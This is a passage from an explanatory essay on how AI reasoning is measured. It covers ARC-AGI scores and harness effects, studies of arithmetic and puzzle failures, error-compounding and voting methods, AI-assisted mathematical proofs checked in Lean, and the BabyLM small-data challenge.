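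Some of the gain came from *refinement loops*, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. The company Poetiq built one around Gemini 3 Pro and reached 54%, at $30 a puzzle. The contest that year limited entrants to modest hardware. NVIDIA's winning team, NVARC, got 24% from a 4-billion-parameter model by combining test-time training with a large set of artificial practice puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts NVARC's cost at 20 cents a puzzle.

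Large models may also have been trained on artificial puzzles. A developer can have a model invent ARC puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Doing this millions of times would cover most of the kinds of rule a hidden test is likely to contain. The foundation believes something like this happened with both versions of ARC, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching ARC's colour code, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

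That shows the model had been exposed to ARC data, but not that it had trained on millions of copies. If it had, the high score would still reflect real skill at grid puzzles, but we could learn little from it about intelligence in Chollet's sense, which depends on how much practice the skill took.

### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The foundation made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones so that practising on the public set would help less than it had before.

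The score measures how many moves a player needs, because a player who understands a game wastes few of them. For each level:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the model's number of moves, and h is roughly the median for the people who finished the level. A model that takes twice that many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer moves than h earns a small bonus, which can't make up for unfinished levels. Later levels count more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

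Squaring makes the scores look harsh, but it can't explain how low they were at launch. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game at the human pace would have scored 6.7%. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it must have failed or struggled even on the introductory levels. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively.

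Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted it if at least two of them finished every level. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that at least two people finished each accepted game, and a typical tester did less well. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

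| Model | Date | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

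The standard scores of the last three models come from the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is still the highest of these scores on the standard harness.

### One model, two scores

In July 2026 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% "scandalous" for a model that could do original mathematics. Later that month OpenAI attributed the low score to the harness, which had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of moves and notes grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

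OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and had it summarise a long history instead of cutting it off, which is called *compaction*. With these changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. Chollet told The Decoder that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if the settings and costs were reported. ARC Prize has since published both kinds of result.

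The difference was larger still for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's settings. The standard run cost $26,098, and the better run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in this part of the test. A person cost roughly $13 per game attempted.

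Constantin (2026) stated her conclusion in her headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. She pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. But GPT-5.6 Sol had only reached 38.3% with much the same settings, on games easier than the hidden ones. The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games. It keeps and condenses what the model has produced, so if a model misunderstands a game, the adapter preserves the misunderstanding.

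Constantin's example raises a question about how the adapter helps. A model with reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to save, yet its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction may have mattered more than saving the reasoning, or the setting may not switch reasoning off completely. Neither company has published separate scores for the two changes.

The higher score is the better one for comparing Astra with people, because the volunteers kept their memories between moves. The lower score is still informative. Astra could write down whatever it would need later, but often failed to write down enough. ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence ought to cope with this constraint, and that using the same plain harness for every model is the fairest way to rank them. That is probably the fairest ranking method, although it puts models trained to rely on stored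 reasoning at a disadvantage.

Some harnesses provide much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the same 25 games where it had scored 13.3%. The researchers reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result, which inflates the score somewhat, but hardly enough to account for the difference.

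However, the method came from people who could study those games, so part of the ability may be theirs. The foundation had already hired researchers to build harnesses around three games, tried the harnesses on other games, and found that they can carry over badly. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The first result shows that the model could read the grid and play well when it had the right strategy, and the second shows that it couldn't always find one by itself, even with help. Judging a harness therefore requires testing it on new games.

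### The offline contest

ARC Prize's annual contest requires entrants to submit a complete system that runs on limited hardware without internet access, which rules out commercial models. The final ranking uses puzzles and games that have never left the foundation's control, so nobody can adjust a harness after seeing the questions.

According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 in the results of 4 December 2026, up from the previous year's winning 24%. Four teams passed 85%. On ARC-AGI-3, the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. A network with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, enough to have won easily in 2025.

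*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. It runs an open language model with 176 billion parameters on a few graphics cards, or on a single one for the games. For the puzzles, several copies of the model each write and test programs, and another copy inspects their solutions. For the games, the model tests an idea with a short series of moves, then records in files the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Its parameters do not change during a game, so all the learning happens in its working text and these files. The system scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

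Tufa Labs takes a similar approach and lets its model play by writing Python code. When the group won an earlier round in June, ARC Prize (2026) reported that hand-made tools had made the model perform worse, and that most of the gain came from better base models and from giving the model the board as a picture. These findings are close to what Sutton would predict, and they make it less likely that the designers' cleverness explains most of the score.

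Case and Danger took the opposite approach in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, which describes AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. AlexNot repeatedly alters and selects candidate programs to find the one that describes a puzzle's examples most compactly, and hand-written pattern detectors guide the search. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Its score was about as good as that of the third-placed entry of 2025, although that entry was tested on hidden puzzles.

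Combined with NVARC, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, so the symbolic part solved puzzles that the network had missed. Marcus recommends this kind of hybrid, but this one scored far below Frieder's system, in which a neural network writes the programs. Case and Danger see AlexNot as a proof of concept for reasoning that people can read and check, and they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

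### Rules in shorthand

ARC Prize read through GPT-6 Astra's games and found that the model had invented a shorthand for its notes in each one. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to plan how to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms, and "rotate=(49,18)" to record which cell to click to turn something. Other models had kept notes like these, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and compact.

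With a tool for running code, Astra wrote a program to find a path through a maze game with guards. It added programs for the rules of combat and the guards' patrols, then wrote another to check its predictions against what happened on the board. Unlike the network that Vafa's group trained on planetary orbits, Astra wrote down its rules in a form that both it and an observer could test.

Astra also learned quickly. In its maximum-effort run through the adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. ARC Prize found that a leading model that can work out a game at all generally plays it in about as few moves as a person. It had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could win the games.

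In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and an OpenAI product now built them. He also called his verdict very tentative, since nobody knew how robust the ability was and OpenAI had said little about how the system worked.

Nobody seems to have built symbolic machinery into Astra, however. ARC Prize's basic harness provides no tools, and the model produced the shorthand as it produces any other text. OpenAI could be running extra software behind its interface, as ARC Prize acknowledges, so outsiders can't be certain that nobody added such machinery. If nobody did, Marcus was right that a system does better in an unfamiliar world if it writes down explicit rules and works with them, but wrong if he thought that engineers would have to supply the symbols because a network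 would not come up with them itself.

The notes are also weaker evidence about the record score than they seem. They matter most in the standard harness, where Astra can carry nothing else forward, and where it scored 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a run that also kept private reasoning, which ARC Prize could not read. That reasoning may use the same shorthand or look quite different. Someone could measure how much the shorthand contributes by making Astra write its notes in plain sentences of the same length and seeing how far the score falls.

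### Does each version move the target?

The foundation has published three tests in seven years and is preparing a fourth. It calls the gap between AI and people a moving target by definition, and a critic might say that such a gap can't close. ARC's designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, so AI will nearly always score low on a new version at first. The 0.5% score in March 2026 showed that such tasks still existed, but it wasn't an estimate of how far machines were from people in general.

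But the designers announced ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, when language models could do next to nothing on ARC-AGI-1, so they were not simply inventing new demands after models had met the old ones. When they launched ARC-AGI-3, they said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The new versions also measure something the old ones missed. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% in September, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 5.8% and 72.4%, respectively. Different harnesses may account for some of that gap, since ARC Prize's list seems to give each model's best run on any harness. Even so, two models this far apart are probably not equally good at exploring an unfamiliar game.

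The explanations for the low scores deserve more scrutiny than the changes of format. Chollet's claim that more pretraining would not solve ARC-AGI-1 has held up for seven years. The foundation expected machines to keep needing more moves than people, and that held for about six months. Its broader claim, that AI reasoning stays tied to what a model already knows while human reasoning does not, is harder to test. It is probably also too generous to people, who reason better about familiar things too. Astra learned the hidden games, which were meant to be unlike anything in a model's training, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games it had practised on.

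That missing number matters a lot under Chollet's definition, because counting moves measures only the experience a player needs after the game begins. It leaves out earlier experience, which may be a childhood of toys and puzzles for a person and an undisclosed amount of training for Astra. ARC Prize can show that Astra learns a new game in fewer moves than most people who finish it, but it can't yet say whether Astra or a person is more efficient overall.

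Each version has also lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-2 about one. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 within six months, though no model had done so on the standard harness by early December. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether a system can invent ideas instead of applying known ones.

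## Long puzzles and mathematical proof

GPT-6 Astra learned its games by working out their rules, but a common view is that language models do not reason at all and only imitate the steps that usually follow similar questions in their training data. Researchers at Apple argued this in two widely discussed studies, one on school arithmetic and one on logic puzzles. A year or two later, AI systems were proving some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. The number of steps in a task and whether anything checks them explain much of this contrast.

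### Five small kiwis

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and by 2024 the best models got about 95% of its test questions right. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that contamination had helped. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also wrote harder versions with added conditions, and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models.

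In one altered problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
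| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 46.0% | 40.1% | 4.5% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The new names and numbers lowered most models' scores by a few points and GPT-4o's by almost nothing. Even those small drops are uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, but critics objected that this score was itself an estimate from a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' test.

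The irrelevant remarks lowered scores far more, and a fall of 32 points is too large for the choice of test to matter. The stronger models still did not recover when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark. Some of the remarks are confusing, though. In one problem, the solver has to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins", and a child might wonder why the donation is mentioned. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary this much, but they gave no scores for pupils.

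They concluded that the models were matching patterns, partly because accuracy fell faster and faster as they added conditions. But their own table shows the kind of improvement we would expect if the models instead lacked scale or a component. Within the Gemma family, the loss from two added conditions shrank from about nine-tenths of the score to about a quarter as the models grew, and o1-preview lost nothing. Reasoning models from 2025 also kept their accuracy on ordinary school arithmetic when Gema and colleagues added irrelevant numbers, although they still made mistakes on some odder questions.

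### Puzzles that get longer

For their second study, the Apple researchers wanted problems whose difficulty they could raise one notch at a time. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles:

- *Tower of Hanoi:* move a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
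- *Checker Jumping:* swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing:* take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- *Blocks World:* rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move. The main comparison was between versions of the same base model with and without trained reasoning: the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

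On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, every model scored close to zero, starting at around eight discs for the Tower of Hanoi. As puzzles neared the size where the reasoning models failed, those models also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

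*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about ten tokens to write down, so 13 discs need some 82,000 tokens, which is more than the limit. One model wrote that it would stop listing moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

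The complaint about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger sizes. They also dropped towers of more than 12 discs. The token limit cannot explain the remaining failures, as Lawsen admits, because a solution for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens. A decision to stop early cannot explain them either, because the first illegal move in failed eight-disc attempts typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen's program is also weak evidence of reasoning, since it appears in many textbooks.

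River Crossing remains the best evidence for the pattern-matching diagnosis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11, so length can't explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few River Crossing solutions because they are rare on the web.

### One mistake in a thousand

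Length matters for the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each move right with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes n moves with probability p^n. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move has about a 36% chance (0.999^1,023) of solving the puzzle.

| Accuracy per move | 5 discs (31 moves) | 8 discs (255 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) | Length with an even chance of success |
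|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | 69 moves |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 693 moves |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 6,931 moves |

The last column is ln(0.5) / ln(p). An ordinary exam would hardly distinguish between these three models, but each can complete about ten times as many steps as the one above it. A sudden collapse on long puzzles therefore needn't mean that the model has reached the limit of what it understands.

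But this formula doesn't fit Apple's results very well. A first error around move 40 implies an accuracy of about 97.5% per move, and a model with that accuracy would solve the five-disc tower less than half the time. The actual model solved it almost every time. It also tended to get further with ten discs than with 12, so its error rate evidently depended on the puzzle.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found one reason why error rates change. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training, so any errors came from execution.

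Nearly all the models got the first step right. Even the best in the first experiment, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had usually made a mistake by turn 15. Larger models lasted longer, even though smaller ones could also do a single step almost perfectly. The models also got less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they included, the more errors the model made at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a network trained to continue text will follow a series of mistakes with another mistake.

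Making the models larger did not fix this. Some models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but still got worse when the record contained errors. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That may be because they had learned to aim for the right answer. It may also be because the software removed their old reasoning after each turn, since hiding the earlier record helped ordinary models too.

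In a final experiment, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in one answer with at least 80% reliability. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. DeepSeek-R1 added over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432, and GPT-5 added 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99% accuracy per number and Claude's to 99.95%. The task is simple bookkeeping, and Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

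### A million moves without an error

A tower with 20 discs needs 1,048,575 moves. For even a 50% chance of finishing, a model working alone could afford about one error in 1.5 million moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without trained reasoning. Their system, MAKER, works like this:

1. A fresh copy of the model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns one move and the position that results.
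2. The system throws the answer away if it is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because the model is often confused in such cases.
3. Other copies answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning position goes to the next copy.

If a single answer is right with probability p, and a lead of k votes decides, then in the simplest case:

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

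With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle has about a 99.9% chance of success. The calculation assumes that different copies make unrelated mistakes. This was roughly true here, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Voting on complete solutions would not have worked. At 99% accuracy per move, a model produces a correct solution for ten discs about once in 29,000 attempts, so the candidates would almost never include a correct one. Working one move at a time also means that no copy has a long record of earlier mistakes in its context, which caused self-conditioning.

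Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying the method didn't help. MAKER supplied it too, so the improvement came from splitting the task and comparing answers at every step. These procedures added a missing part around the network without changing the network itself. However, people chose the strategy and decided what counts as a step, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could work out for itself how to split a task well.

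### A conjecture about waves

A mathematical proof is also a long chain of steps, and one wrong step can invalidate it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge stated in 1991. He conjectured that when waves focus, extreme focusing is always brief, so a wave is usually much less concentrated than at its peak. For example, a ring-shaped ripple that closes in on its centre becomes very tall when it arrives, but only for an instant.

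According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the local smoothing conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's proof covers every dimension. The proof also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, two well-known problems that follow from local smoothing. The Kakeya conjecture is that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction can't have a lower dimension than the space around it, even though it can have zero volume. Wang and Zahl had proved this for three dimensions only the year before OpenAI's proof.

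The key to the new proof is an auxiliary partial differential equation that the model constructed. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in Lean the next day, and later published both. *Lean* is a language in which people or programs can write mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, we first define "even" as "equal to 2k for some whole number k". We then write the square as 4k², rewrite that as 2 × (2k²), and state that 2k² is a whole number. Lean accepts each line only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, earlier lines, or theorems that Lean has already checked. It would reject this proof without the statement that 2k² is a whole number.

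The Lean version came a day later, so the original argument must have been right, or close to it, before the formal check. But OpenAI announces its successes, and not all of its proofs have been formally checked. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of an earlier release, lists 188 papers by an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Some of the papers have no Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some of those "could have issues".

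Lean played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm, the day after the announcement, that every step was valid. If Claude had written the proof without any checking and made one error per million lines, it would have contained 17 errors.

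### What Lean leaves to people

Lean can't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people care about. Yates (2026) made this point in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, on the day of Alpöge's announcement. If a definition accidentally describes something that doesn't exist, Lean will accept almost any claim about it. So people still have to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, although these are usually far shorter than the proof.

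They also have to notice which claims the Lean file covers. On 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. This means that calculus works differently on it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes that one such space exists. The claim that there are infinitely many appears only in the accompanying papers.

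These proofs should count as evidence against the pattern-matching diagnosis, because the original evidence for it was wrong answers to much easier questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and stressed novelty because it rules out memorised solutions. Nobody could have memorised a proof of local smoothing in all dimensions, and Lean confirmed that its steps are logical. One could object that the definition is about the process of reasoning, while Lean checks only the finished proof. But anyone who makes this objection has to say what test a pattern-matcher would still fail.

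### What brought the improvement

Larger Gemma models did better on school arithmetic, and larger Qwen3 models did better on running totals. Each comparison is within one model family, so it comes fairly close to isolating the effect of scale.

Using inference-time compute for written reasoning helped more on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that asking an ordinary model to write out its steps let it do longer sums. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason could do much longer ones. As with ARC, the question is whether that counts as scaling or as adding a missing part.

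It is less clear whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Shojaee and colleagues gave models with and without trained reasoning the same total number of tokens to solve competition problems from MATH-500, and counted a problem as solved if any one of several attempts was right. The two kinds of model did about equally well. The reasoning models did better on problems from a 2024 contest, and their lead was larger on problems from 2025. Either the newer problems needed better reasoning, or the ordinary models had benefited from seeing the older ones in training.

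This matters for mathematics because, with a proof checker, only one of many attempts has to be correct. If Lean checks the attempts, a model that finds a proof once in a thousand tries can be as useful as one that finds it every time, provided somebody pays for the tries. Lean can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so it can improve training as well as the final result. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each factor contributed to the proofs of 2026, because that would require running the unreleased models with one factor removed at a time.

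### The argument from syllogisms

Some researchers still think that training on data can never produce real logic. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) argues this using *syllogisms*, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". There are 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. The paper defines symbolic-level reasoning as being able to recognise every valid form and construct a counterexample to every invalid one.

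GPT-5 judged all 256 forms in four wordings, from ordinary words to long random strings. It got 98% to 100% of the judgements right, depending on the wording, but gave both a correct judgement and a correct explanation only 90% to 93% of the time. With random strings, every judgement was right but 25 explanations were wrong.

This finding is useful because a score based on answers alone would have hidden it. Dong and colleagues then argue that a system that always gives the right answer can never go on to learn the right reasons, because training stops once accuracy reaches 100%. This holds only if training rewards nothing but the final answer. Developers can also reward the steps, and Lean can check them automatically, since it rejects a faulty proof even when the conclusion is true. Pretraining also optimises loss, which can keep falling after accuracy has reached 100%.

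Another of their arguments concerns how language models choose words. In traditional logic, "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply both "all A are C" and "some A are C". A model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 100%, so it can't give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100%. But these are probabilities of writing a word, not of a statement being true. A model can write both conclusions, one after the other, or answer "valid" when asked about each.

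Dong and colleagues also trained a small network that reads syllogisms as pairs of circles. On randomly generated circles, its accuracy rose from 56% to 97.8% over 19 rounds of extra training, each focused on its mistakes. They interpret the remaining 2.2% error as a limit, but an experiment with one small network can't establish what unlimited data would do. Their argument about unanticipated inputs is stronger. After they taught the network to reject pictures with a missing circle, it still made mistakes on half-circles, and they argue that if it were trained on half-circles, it would still fail on other fragments. Similarly, the Go program learned to defend against one kind of ring but then lost to another.

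The standard is so strict that people would fail it too, since they make many errors with syllogisms, especially when a conclusion sounds believable. It may be right for software that must never make a logical error, but it doesn't measure a gap between people and machines. Developers can also pair a network with a symbolic checker such as Lean, which can guarantee that a proof is valid. Marcus would presumably welcome this neurosymbolic combination.

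### Fields without a checker

Nearly all the successes so far involve tasks where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do in most fields. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved both kinds of task, because Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, that version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". No program can reliably reject a confusing explanation the way Lean can reject an invalid step. The comparison is a little unfair, since possibly nobody could explain this proof briefly.

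OpenAI's announcement of 26 October contained a similar contrast. Alongside local smoothing, it included a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and an existence proof for the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force. Local smoothing and the refutation came with Lean proofs. For the existence proof, 杨 reports that OpenAI turned to a panel of experts that included Nobel laureates in physics. Expert review is also a check, but it is too slow and expensive to repeat millions of times during a model's training.

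MAKER's voting can be done without knowing the right answer, which might make it useful for other tasks, but it depends on recognising when two good answers are the same. Copies of a model that choose the right disc agree exactly, whereas two good legal opinions may have hardly a sentence in common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which brings back some of the unreliability that voting was meant to remove. Voting also fails when most copies make the same mistake, which is more likely with a common misconception than with a slip in moving a disc.

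There is reason to expect some reasoning skills to carry over to other fields. Breaking a problem into parts, noticing a contradiction and abandoning a bad idea are useful in law and history as well as in algebra, so a model that has practised them may use them there too. As far as anyone has reported, the models that resisted self-conditioning had not trained on lists of words and running totals. But sums and the ARC games are both very easy to check, so these results show that reasoning carries over to new tasks with definite answers, which is a smaller step than carrying over to law or history.

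Evidence about other fields is scarce, partly because they lack a checker, which makes both training and measurement difficult. In a direct test, one model would write legal opinions or historical arguments before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming alone, and experts would compare the two sets of writing blind. Paid work, where a client decides whether the result is good enough, comes closer to such a test than any puzzle does.

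## Learning from as little data as a child

Before a language model proves a theorem, it trains on far more text than any mathematician could read, whereas children learn to talk from a few years of conversation. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

In 2023 Alex Warstadt, Leshem Choshen and colleagues started the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text. They used an estimate that children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, and rounded the total up to 100 million. Current language models typically learn from trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

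In the table, a token counts as three quarters of an English word. The GPT-2 figure comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which gives the size of an open collection that closely resembles GPT-2's training text.

| Model | Training text | Multiple of a child's 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | About 9 billion tokens | 70 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | 2,000 |
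| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion tokens | 10,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion tokens | 110,000 |

Patel and Han give a rough figure of hundreds of trillions of tokens for the data the largest recent models are trained on, which would be over a million times what a child hears.

Most of the gaps so far were in scores, and more data often narrowed them. This gap is in how much data the learner uses. Each model in the table was more capable than the one before but further from learning from as little data as a child does. Developers can still scale the network or the computing power while keeping the text fixed, but the kind of scaling that improved language models most also adds text, which widens this gap.

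The gap also matters in practice because the supply of human text is finite, as Sutton stresses, and many languages and specialised fields have never had much of it. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of child-appropriate text in 45 languages, mentions that researchers could find no public text of this kind in isiXhosa, a South African language.

### The BabyLM Challenge

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current BabyLM rules. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. They may choose their own text or use the organisers' collection, of which a little over a quarter is speech addressed to children. The rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles, Simple English Wikipedia and recorded conversation.

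Since 2025, a model may train on no more than ten times its word limit in total, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes through the text. The organisers added this rule after finding that entries that used more computing power scored higher in 2024. Some had gone through the text hundreds of times, while no child hears every sentence that often.

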